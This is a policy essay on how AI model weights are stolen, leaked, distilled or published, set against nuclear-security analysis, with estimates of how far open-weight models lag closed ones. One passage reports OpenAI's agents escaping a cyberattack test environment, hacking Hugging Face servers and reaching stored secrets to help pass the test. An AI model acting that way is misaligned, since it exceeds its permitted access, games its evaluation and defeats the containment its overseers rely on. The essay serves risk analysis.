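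Both sides also appeal to competition. A company may lose its lead to a less careful rival if it slows down for security, as Anthropic feared, or to a thief if its security is poor. Suppose that a developer is twelve months ahead, that strict security would shorten its lead by three months, and that a theft would wipe out the rest. If security cut the chance of theft from 50 to 10 percent, the expected lead would rise from 6 months to 8.1. If it cut the chance from 20 to 10 percent, the expected lead would fall from 9.6 months to 8.1. With these invented figures, strict security increases the expected lead if the original chance of theft exceeds about a third.

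Nobody has a reliable estimate of that chance. The calculation also includes only the company's own lead, not the harm a thief could do with the model, so a company that relied on it would tend to spend too little on security. Gekker and colleagues want public money for protections that no single company can justify commercially. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach SL5, partly because AI will make attackers with fewer resources more capable too.

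## How model weights have actually spread

RAND's threat analysis shows that capable attackers could steal model weights, but there is very little public evidence that anyone has stolen them from a leading developer. Developers deliberately published most of the weights now in circulation. In the two best-known leaks, the developer had already given the weights to someone it trusted.

### Theft without a missing file

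As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, and no incident since then clearly changes that. The closest involves Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports two break-ins in October. In the second, criminals reached the company's development machines through a cloud provider and got datasets and "other AI-related data". That phrase could cover a customer's model weights, but it doesn't establish that the criminals took any.

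The lack of confirmed thefts is weaker evidence that none have happened than it would be for uranium, because copying weights leaves no gap in an inventory. The victim has to notice the copying in its logs, and may then prefer not to tell its investors and customers. Many uranium smugglers were caught while looking for a buyer, which an intelligence agency doesn't need if it wants to use the stolen model itself.

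The absence of publicly known thefts is more reassuring if thefts usually become public. Suppose each theft had a one in five chance of becoming public. After three thefts, there would still be about an even chance that none was publicly known (0.8³ = 0.51). After ten, that chance would be about 11 percent. With these invented numbers, the absence of known thefts is decent evidence against frequent theft but weak evidence on whether a state has quietly taken one or two valuable models.

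A developer might be able to recognise a stolen model once the thief starts using it. Bengio and colleagues describe research on marking weights with hidden patterns and on working out whether one model is a modified version of another. However, a thief may be able to remove the marks by altering the weights, a problem researchers have not solved. Both techniques also require some access to the suspect model, which a thief can prevent by keeping it on a private network.

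### Leaks by trusted recipients

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people had already downloaded the weights and were adapting the smaller models to run on ordinary computers.

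A similar leak happened in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a model to Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. People who tried it suspected that it came from the French company Mistral. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model, and said the copy carried a watermark. Mistral had built the model by further training Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published.

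Both leaks began with a deliberate transfer. Meta and Mistral chose the first recipients but couldn't control what those recipients did next, much as the United States lost track of some of the Stinger missiles it had sent to Afghanistan. Better security at Meta's offices would not have prevented the LLaMA leak, but Meta could have reduced the risk by approving fewer researchers or by letting them use the model on its servers without giving them the files.

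These leaks are known because the people responsible posted the weights publicly. Someone who passed the same files to a single company or government might never have been noticed. People who want to keep a model for themselves are therefore less likely to appear in the record than people who want to share it.

Neither leak gave the public an ability it would otherwise have lacked for long. In July 2023, less than five months after the LLaMA leak, Meta published the more capable Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most businesses to use it. Mensch described the leaked Mistral model as old and only suggested that the uploader credit the company. Developers would have much more to lose from a leak of weights they intended to keep private.

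### What Linwei Ding took

The best-documented theft from a leading AI developer did not involve model weights, as far as the charges show. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took information about its AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer for training and running models. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors said he began copying files to a personal account in May 2022 and uploaded more than 1,000 over the next year. He downloaded the material to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before leaving the company.

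While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China that proposed to train large AI models. Prosecutors said the company's documents showed plans to copy and improve Google's computing platform, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. They also said he tried to hide what he was doing by having an intern use his badge to make it look as though he was at the office when he was in China.

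In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than twelve months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution.

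Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The US government announced sanctions against his associates in October, Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft tied to ex-Google engineer*.

Ding's case is a clear example of insider theft and supports RAND's warning that staff with authorised access are a serious danger. It is less useful for judging how hard it would be to steal weights, because Ding copied documents his job allowed him to see, and weight files are much larger and easier to restrict.

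The case also shows one difficulty with deterring states from stealing AI technology, which the experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked as their top priority. Prosecutors had a named suspect, a full trial and thousands of pages of evidence, but could not prove that he meant to help a government. Officials can, however, impose sanctions without meeting a criminal court's standard of proof.

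### Break-ins that were not reported as weight thefts

People can gain access to a restricted model without getting a copy of it. Anthropic let only selected organisations use Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes how a contractor's employee, helped by information from a data breach at another company, reached the model anyway and shared access with colleagues. The group reportedly gave Mythos only simple tasks, such as making websites, to avoid attracting attention. This failure of custody was less lasting than a loss of weights would have been, because Anthropic can shut off unauthorised users of its own servers.

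AI agents have caused other security failures at their own developers. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks when they escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Conger, in *Autonomous Threat*, reports that they were looking for clues to help them pass the test. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026), the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and got into OpenAI's own systems, where they reached hundreds of stored secrets. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites press reports that models from Google and Meta had also hacked outside companies. None of these incidents was reported as a theft of weights. The OpenAI case is still a bad sign for custody, because an agent that starts inside a developer's network has some of the advantages of a human insider, and these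 agents got past barriers that OpenAI had built to contain them.

### Who publishes weights, and why

Chinese companies published the strongest open-weight models of mid-2026, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and other tasks that produced most of Anthropic's rapid growth. By contrast, they say nobody used DeepSeek's R1, the open-weight model that caused a sensation in January 2025, for economically valuable work.

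American companies disagree about whether frontier models should be open. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists Anthropic and OpenAI as favouring closed frontier models, and Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face as favouring openness. Companies' releases don't always match these positions. The research organisation Epoch AI lists two OpenAI models from August 2025 as open-weight, while Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, is available only through Meta's own servers. Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models but not those of its more powerful Gemini models. Alibaba, a leading Chinese publisher of weights, also keeps some of its recent models closed.

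Users have good reasons to want open weights. A hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. Researchers can examine how the model works, and speakers of a language the developer neglected can adapt the model to it. A business that depends on an open-weight model doesn't have to worry that the developer will change or withdraw it.

Companies probably have various reasons for giving away models that were so expensive to train. A developer that trails the leaders may attract users by offering free what its rivals charge for, and may benefit from the improvements that others make. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains when more organisations run their own models. These motives have little in common with those of a government arming an ally. The publisher doesn't need to share an enemy with the people who download the model, or even know who they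 are.

The public record shows no case of a developer knowingly sending its weights to a terrorist group. That is less reassuring than the similar record for nuclear weapons, because a group can download a published model and may not need a data centre to run it. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

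### How far behind the published models are

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones in the first five months of 2026. It compared them on an index that combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model then available, found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been clearly better, and averaged the time since that date. Its previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

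The result depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI repeatedly resampled its benchmark scores and treated an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 percent of the samples. This test is lenient because an open-weight model can pass even if it is probably worse than the closed model. If the open-weight model's estimated score had to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag would be six months.

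Epoch AI thinks its figure may still be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers concentrate on improving scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests might exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open-weight models through outside providers, some of which may run them badly. The index also leaves out unreleased models, and a closed developer may use its best model internally for months before outsiders can test it.

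A general index can also hide differences between skills, so governments have looked separately at the skills that could do the most harm. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

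AISI first tested the models on 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular hacking skill. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as one released five months before it. AISI also had models attack simulated computer networks by themselves. One of these simulations has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in it as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than another closed model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability, so V4-Pro lagged the frontier by more than seven months on this test.

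| Measurement | Published | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | July 2026 | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The last two rows come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The furniture test, which measures visual and spatial reasoning, has little bearing on security, but it shows that the general four-month figure doesn't apply to every skill.

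AISI warns against using its results, which cover only cyber abilities, to estimate the lag in other fields such as biology. It ran fewer simulated networks than short tasks and considers the network results weaker evidence. The networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack. But AISI may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

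All these estimates measure how long ago a closed model could do what the best open-weight model can do now. That may differ from how long open-weight models will take to catch up next time. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 came out two months later and matched models from before those jumps. AISI says it can't predict from its results whether open-weight models will make similar jumps.

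Kimi K3 was an early test, evaluated jointly by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Decoder reports that at offensive hacking it beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models. CAISI had earlier judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work when it came out, but still well below the strongest closed American models. When the leading models are improving quickly, a lag of a few months can still mean a wide difference in ability.

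A model that is several months behind can still be dangerous. The makers of the Firefox browser publish the code for security fixes before users receive the update. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. Open-weight models can also be cheap to run. AISI estimates that one long attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's older closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

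### Testing before publication

Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall the copies of a published model that people have already downloaded. Websites can still remove their copies, which makes the model harder for casual users to find. A company that discovers a dangerous flaw in a closed model can change the model, add a filter or withdraw it, but the publisher of an open-weight model has to find the flaw before release.

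A warning after release would be least useful for open-weight models, so governments have particular reason to test these models beforehand. But The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary testing framework, as of August 2026, leaves out open-source models, although it considers their safeguards far weaker than those of closed models. There may be practical reasons for this, since the United States can't make a Chinese company take part in a voluntary scheme.

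In 2024 America's National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify limiting open weights, but it recommended that the government develop the capacity to monitor the risks and act if they grew. That was a reasonable judgement about the models of the time, but it needs revisiting as open-weight models get better at tasks such as hacking.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little to prevent misuse once its weights are published. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites researchers who undid the safety training of the largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200 in computing costs. Another group removed protections from a closed model through a service that let users customise it, but the company can suspend such a service.

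AISI met little resistance from recent open-weight models even without altering them. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but complied when the testers asked again. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 also helped with offensive hacking without refusing.

Developers can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data. If someone then strips out the safety training, the model will comply with harmful requests but lack some of the relevant knowledge. Bengio and colleagues consider this useful, including for models that a company plans to publish, but enormous datasets are hard to filter without mistakes. Filtering is also less promising for knowledge about hacking than for knowledge about pathogens, because writing and repairing ordinary software requires much of the same knowledge as hacking.

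Some companies have rules against publishing certain models. Under the version of Meta's policy that Bengio and colleagues summarise, for example, the company would not release a model that it judged to pose a high cyber, chemical or biological risk. Such policies leave the judgement to the company that wants to publish. A common test is how much the release would add to the risk from models and other tools that people already have. This test is sensible for a single decision, but each new model can look only slightly riskier than the last, and after many releases the total increase may be large.

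### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, can be very cheap. In March 2023, Stanford researchers used an OpenAI model to write 52,000 examples of how to follow instructions and trained the smallest LLaMA model on them, for less than $600 in total. The resulting model behaved somewhat like OpenAI's on simple requests but was far less capable overall.

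By 2026 American developers were accusing Chinese companies of distillation on a much larger scale. In February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so many may have looked like ordinary busy customers. The figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accused.

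DeepSeek had responded to earlier suspicions in 2025, when it described how it trained R1. It said that the underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which contained text written by OpenAI's models, but that it had not deliberately added such text in the final phase of the underlying model's training. This explanation is plausible, since the web contains a lot of AI-generated text. But it does not address Anthropic's later claim about fraudulent accounts, which would be hard to explain as an accident.

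In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, described distillation as "stealing", according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. Distillation leaves the weights on the developer's servers, so the word is misleading if it suggests that someone took the model. Custody has not failed, and the developer has not transferred the weights to anyone. It has sold answers to a customer who used them in a forbidden way and may have lied to get an account. That resembles the sale of plague bacteria to Larry Wayne Harris more than Smirnov's theft of uranium. The defences also differ from those that protect weight files, because a developer can guard against distillation by checking its customers and watching for suspicious patterns of use.

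Distillation also copies a model less completely than theft does. A distilled model learns only from a sample of the original's answers, so it may miss abilities the original rarely displays or refuses to use. The Decoder suggests distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did poorly on hacking tests. If American developers block their models from answering advanced hacking requests, a competitor distilling those models will have fewer good examples to train on. A thief with the weights could remove the restrictions and use the full model.

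Transformer points out that nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of Kimi K3's ability comes from distillation and how much from its developers' own work. This matters for the penalties that American officials were considering, because if distillation contributed little, stopping it would hardly slow the company down. Transformer prefers tighter controls on exports of advanced chips. It cites DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model but could get only 16,000. A company with a large supply of a rival's answers still needs computing power to turn them into a competitive model.

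## Which parts of the nuclear ranking hold for model weights

Bunn and others rank weak custody as a greater nuclear risk than deliberate transfer. Their reasons depend on facts about uranium, plutonium and the governments that hold them, and only some of those facts have counterparts for model weights. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of such work object that AI has uses throughout the economy, that it is hard to detect and that private companies develop much of it. Hatz replies that it is still useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

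The ranking rests on six premises. They hold much better for weights that a developer withholds than for weights it has published.

| Premise | Withheld weights | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| The asset is scarce and hard to make | Yes, until a published model catches up | No |
| The holder can notice a loss | Only by detecting the copying | There is nothing left to lose |
| The holder fears being traced | Probably, if it gives them to terrorists | No, it announces the release |
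| Transfer gives up something valuable | The lead, but not the model | Some revenue, perhaps, but it may gain users |
| Few sites hold it | Usually | No |
| The recipient can use it | With enough computing power | With enough computing power |

### How long weights stay scarce

A terrorist group can neither enrich uranium nor train a frontier model. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) put the cost of a frontier training run at $10 million to $100 million, not counting the full price of the machines. He expected it to reach $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade if past trends continued. A developer that guards its finished weights is therefore protecting something a small group could not produce.

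But model weights don't stay scarce the way uranium does. One copy of a model can become thousands, while a stock of highly enriched uranium is enough for only a limited number of bombs. Other developers also catch up, and once one of them publishes an equally good model, the scarcity of the original weights no longer matters. A group that has no uranium doesn't benefit in this way from progress in other countries' enrichment plants.

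In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, an essay for AI Frontiers, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) point out that even the oldest nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the strategic value of AI depends on how well it performs. This describes competition between states well, but it is less true of some kinds of harm. A model good enough to guide a novice through making a pathogen will still be good enough after better models appear. A model that finds software flaws, however, becomes less dangerous as companies fix them.

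Weights are therefore more like a stolen design or a bacterial culture than a quantity of fissile metal. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares them with secret information about weapons of mass destruction, such as a bioweapon "cookbook", which becomes "irreversibly proliferated" once it is public. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) says that open weights "resemble encryption more than centrifuges", and notes that attempts to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s failed because people could copy the code.

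None of these comparisons is exact. Khan's centrifuge plans were useless without parts that Pakistan had to buy abroad, whereas weights are a finished product. A large model needs expensive chips to run, while a culture grows in cheap broth. The encryption comparison suits published models better than withheld ones, because programmers could write encryption software from a published description of the method, but nobody can reconstruct a frontier model's weights from a description.

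### Noticing a theft and tracing a gift

A government that discovers uranium is missing can try to find it. A developer that discovers its weights were stolen is probably too late, because police who seize one copy can't know whether there are others. Preventing theft therefore matters even more for weights than for uranium, but the developer has less evidence that its precautions are working.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) face a similar problem in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They want governments to be able to check how a model is used, but watching every copy is difficult. One of their more promising solutions is to keep the weights inside a data centre and monitor that data centre closely.

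Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a developer could announce that its weights contain hidden backdoors, so a thief who used them might be open to attack. The announcement could be a bluff. It might deter an intelligence agency that wanted to build the model into its own systems, but it would matter less to a group that only wanted to run the model on an isolated computer to get answers.

The important question about a deliberate transfer is whether investigators could trace the model to its supplier. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI-assisted attacks may be harder to trace even to the attackers. Finding the supplier would be harder still, because a virus or piece of malware may contain no evidence of which model helped make it.

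If police found the files on the attackers' computers, they might be able to identify the developer. As with uranium, this would not show whether the developer had given the model away or lost it. The number of suspects would depend on how good the model was. Only a few developers could have supplied a model far better than anything published, but an attack that a published model could have supported would not narrow the list of suspects.

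### What the supplier gives up

Bunn argues that a government would be reluctant to hand terrorists its greatest military power. This argument is weaker for weights because the supplier keeps its own copy. The supplier would still lose exclusive access, and the recipient might publish the model or sell it to a rival. That risk is serious for a government or company with a large lead, but smaller for one that is behind.

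Horowitz and Kahn say that companies have an incentive to make their models widely available because doing so is profitable. This is true of access to models, but a company can sell access to millions of people without giving any of them the weights. Commercial pressure leads a company to publish weights only where that brings in more users or other business than keeping them would.

### Where the copies are and who can run them

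Bunn's advice to improve the weakest sites applies with more force to model weights, because a thief can steal the whole model from the least secure server that holds a complete copy, whereas a kilogram of HEU stolen from a research reactor isn't enough for a bomb. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company met even SL3, RAND's standard for stopping criminal groups and insiders.

Using the weights takes computing power, which is unevenly distributed. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15 percent. Only 30 countries host public cloud centres with the chips that AI needs. A group that wanted to run thousands of hacking agents at once would have trouble finding the machines or hiding what it was doing on them.

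A group that only wanted technical advice would need much less computing power. The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022, fell more than 280-fold in two years. Computing power is therefore an obstacle to using the newest models on a large scale, but the obstacle shrinks every year for any particular model.

Developers might be able to make stolen weights harder to use. Hatz mentions proposals for an AI version of permissive action links, the coded locks that stop unauthorised people from setting off a nuclear weapon. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list models that run only on particular hardware, so a leaked copy would be of little use elsewhere. They rate the technology's readiness as low, which on their scale means it has no working prototype.

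### Why deterrence doesn't stop publication

The comparison with nuclear weapons fails most clearly for open-weight release. A government that gave terrorists a bomb would need to hide its role, but a company that publishes its weights wants credit for them. Publication is usually lawful and can be good for business.

A state that secretly gave away a bomb would face a terrible penalty if it were identified, whereas a developer that publishes model weights is known to be responsible but usually faces no penalty. Governments could introduce penalties for publication more easily than they could solve the problem of tracing a secret transfer. Hendrycks and colleagues would presume developers partly responsible when someone uses their AI systems to cause great harm, such as by making a weapon of mass destruction.

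Existing law takes a small step in this direction. According to Gomes, the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes companies liable for defective software whether or not they were at fault. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but covers open-weight models that form part of a commercial product. A victim would still have to link the harm to a particular model, which may be impossible if the attackers could have used any of several models.

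Hendrycks and colleagues also propose an international agreement not to publish models above certain levels of ability, such as that of an expert virologist. They think publishing a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than its theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to make a bioweapon. On this view, the most dangerous way for weights to spread is deliberate publication, which better custody can't prevent.

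Such an agreement would be easier to monitor than most arms control, since a government can't publish a model in secret. The difficulty would be deciding, before release, whether a model exceeded the agreed limit. Wrongly blocking a useful model would keep it from hospitals and researchers, but nobody could undo the release of a dangerous one after people had downloaded the weights.

### Giving a withheld model to a hostile group

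The nuclear argument that deliberate transfer is unlikely may still hold for a model that a government or company keeps from the public. Giving the weights to a terrorist group would be secret and almost certainly illegal. A government would risk retaliation, and a company would risk its business and its executives' freedom. Neither could be sure that the group would follow its wishes or keep the weights to itself.

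A sponsor also has the better option of running the model on its own computers and letting the group send questions, since it could then see what the group was doing and cut it off. It cannot give a group the use of a nuclear weapon without handing over the weapon itself. The option of hosting the model makes a gift of weights less likely, but it may make other help more likely, and a sponsor that only answers questions leaves even less evidence than one that hands over weights.

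The value of giving model weights to a group depends on how much better the model is than those the group can download for free. If published models are nearly as good, the sponsor would take a large risk to provide a small advantage. A model years ahead of them would be worth more to the group, but fewer suspects could have supplied it. The transfer would therefore be easier to trace, provided investigators can tell that the attackers used an advanced model at all.

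A regime that expects to fall is again the exception, and it could send weights abroad much more easily than a warhead. A one-terabyte model takes a little over two hours to copy at one gigabit per second.

An employee who believes everyone should have the technology is another exception, and probably a likelier one. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that some people inside AI companies might release weights because they oppose restrictions or think AIs should be free. That would be insider theft, so companies would have to prevent it by vetting employees and limiting access.

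### Sharing weights with allies

A government might also want to share a withheld model with its allies. Belfield proposes that the United States, its democratic allies and leading companies train frontier models together. Users in the participating countries could access the model over the internet while the weights stayed in one place. Alternatively, the project could send the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each country, which could adapt the model and sell access to it. This would make the model faster to use and give allies more control.

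Belfield compares the second arrangement to a central plant that makes low-enriched uranium and ships it to power stations elsewhere. Inspectors would have to check that the licensees didn't copy the model or retrain it for dangerous purposes, much as the IAEA checks that reactor operators don't divert nuclear material.

According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), the United States pursues arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which receive nuclear fuel and agree not to enrich uranium themselves. Low-enriched uranium can run a power station, but it can't make a bomb without further enrichment. The Bulletin says that AI has no comparable line between civil and military programmes. The same model can help a biologist design a vaccine or a weapon, so a similar arrangement for model weights would be less safe than the nuclear comparison suggests.

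Weakening a model's safeguards also requires no facility comparable to an enrichment plant. Gomes cites a case in which it took ten training examples and cost less than 20 cents. The closest equivalent to low-enriched uranium may be a model whose developer kept dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

Every new holder also adds a place where the weights could leak. If each of ten holders had an independent 2 percent chance of losing them in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is about 18 percent. Belfield takes this danger seriously and cites Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship who was perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project. But he notes that several Americans also spied for Moscow, so excluding allies would not have kept the project's secrets safe.

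Belfield would put the project's computers in the United States, with American agencies in charge of their security. That would protect the training but not copies of the weights sent abroad. Sharing weights with allies is a deliberate transfer, but its main danger is weak custody by the recipient, as when researchers' copies of Meta's LLaMA reached the public. Giving allies access over the internet instead avoids most of that danger, and the United States could withdraw access from an ally that broke the rules.

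### How many months a thief gains

Suppose a developer finishes a model and withholds the weights. A published model matches it after L months, and someone steals the weights in month t. The thief then has the model's abilities for L − t months before anyone can download an equivalent. If the theft comes after month L, the thief gains nothing.

| Months until a published model matches it (L) | Month of the theft (t) | Months gained |
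|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 24 | 1 | 23 |
| 24 | 12 | 12 |

Good custody keeps a closed model's abilities from a thief only until open models catch up. The lags measured in 2026 were mostly between four and seven months, so protecting one finished model keeps its abilities from a terrorist group for about half a year at most. If open models were two years behind, the same security would delay the group several times as long. The case for spending on custody is therefore stronger when open models are further behind closed ones.

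The value of a few months depends on how people use them. Horowitz and Kahn say that export controls provide time before competitors catch up, and that the main question is how to use it. Hendrycks and colleagues also treat non-proliferation as a way to gain time, during which governments could strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Three months might be enough to fix flaws in a web browser, but would not be enough to replace the software in a power grid, which may go without updates for years.

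A state might gain more from three months of early access to a stolen model than a terrorist group would from 23, because the state has the chips to run the model at scale and can use it to improve its own models. A state that stole each new model would also always be ahead of everyone who had to wait for publication.

The calculation has several weaknesses:

- **The match may be partial.** A published model can equal the closed one on average and still be worse at the skill a thief wants. On AISI's figures, a theft in the first month would give a hacker three months' advantage in short hacking tasks and almost six in attacks on simulated networks.
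- **The clock may start late.** Most estimates of the lag count from the closed model's release. If the developer had used the model internally for three months before that, an early thief would gain up to three months more.
- **Theft can change L.** Imagine that a published model would normally take 24 months to catch up. A company steals the weights in month 1, builds on them and publishes the result in month 6. The thief has had only five months of exclusive use, but everyone else gets the model's abilities 18 months early.

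Distillation can shorten the lag in the same way. If the open models of 2026 were only a few months behind because their makers had trained them on closed models' answers, preventing distillation would lengthen the lag. That would make the closed weights more valuable to steal, so a developer that prevented distillation would have more reason to guard against theft.

### Bunn's formula with one path open to all

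Bunn's model multiplies the chance that a group obtains the material by the chances that it makes a working weapon (Pw) and sets it off at the target (Pd). To apply it to weights, an analyst would have to add a fifth path, public download (u):

Ps = (Po × Pos + Pi × Pis + Pb × Pbs + Pn × Pns + Pu × Pus) × Pw × Pd

If a published model is good enough for what the group wants, the chance that a download succeeds (Pus) is close to 1. A sensible group would always choose to download, so Pu is also close to 1 and the other four paths drop out. The part in brackets is then 1, compared with 0.20 in Bunn's nuclear example, and Ps is Pw × Pd. Making theft harder or deterring governments from handing over weights therefore doesn't reduce the risk.

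Some groups might need a better model than they could download. Suppose, for illustration, that a published model is enough for half of all attempts and that the rest follow Bunn's original figures. The part in brackets is then 0.60. Bunn's custody upgrades cut the chance of acquisition by about 45 percent in his example, but here they would cut it by only about 7 percent.

The number of attempts would probably rise too. Stealing uranium is dangerous and expensive, which keeps most groups from trying, but downloading a file is neither. But Pw should be much lower than the 40 percent Bunn assumed for a group that already had nuclear material, because a model gives advice or writes software, and someone using it to make a pathogen still needs a laboratory and some skill.

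For abilities that are already public, governments therefore have to work on the later steps. Screening DNA orders and improving the security of power stations would reduce Pw and Pd, and vaccines would limit the harm if an attack succeeded. Bunn's original four paths and most of his case for custody still apply to abilities that only withheld models have.

### Guarding weights, publishing them or controlling the chips

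Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to keep dangerous weights from terrorists, as they do with other weapons secrets. Their closest nuclear comparison is for AI chips, which they would track like enriched uranium because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count.

They don't ask developers to keep out the most capable states. They think this could take years of extreme effort and would drive away talent, because more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals. They would settle for stopping well-resourced terrorists and ideological insiders. The SL5 Task Force disagrees and wants weights to be safe even from a state's top-priority operations. Their position makes sense if the main danger is terrorism, but a state that steals a model may also guard it so badly that others can steal it too.

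Horowitz and Kahn reject the nuclear comparison. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others can't get elsewhere. They think AI has no such input. Even chips are reportedly being smuggled past the controls on a large scale, and Chinese companies may eventually make their own. They would regulate AI through standards bodies like those for medicines and aviation. Belfield is more hopeful about controlling chips, because many steps in making them depend on one to three companies, whereas each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

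In 2025 Horowitz and Kahn were also unsure whether AI's help with weapons of mass destruction was a real or hypothetical risk. That is still hard to settle for biological weapons. For hacking, the risk is hard to doubt now that a published model has turned Firefox's security fixes into working attacks.

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, defends openness on different grounds. Most countries can't train a frontier model, so open weights are one of the few ways they can get AI that no foreign company controls. He argues that if governments restrict open models without providing an alternative, people will turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and unsupervised copies, and nobody will be able to see what they are doing.

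His evidence for this displacement is mostly indirect. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips and a survey in which 69 percent of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using forbidden chatbots. Both cases show that people evade restrictions when what they want is available somewhere. If no developer publishes a model with the abilities of an expert virologist, a terrorist group has no unsupervised copy to turn to. The argument is much stronger against restrictions by a single country, because users can switch to another country's models.

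Gomes proposes building controls into new AI chips, which would record large training runs, tie the most capable models to approved machines and check in regularly with a regulator. An international agency with some of the IAEA's functions would oversee the system. He admits that old chips would remain outside it for years and that governments could misuse it for surveillance or to hurt competitors. The system would also do little about models small enough to run on an ordinary computer. Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of both chip-based monitoring and controls on consumer hardware as low, but they see no technical obstacle to limiting the release of dangerous models.

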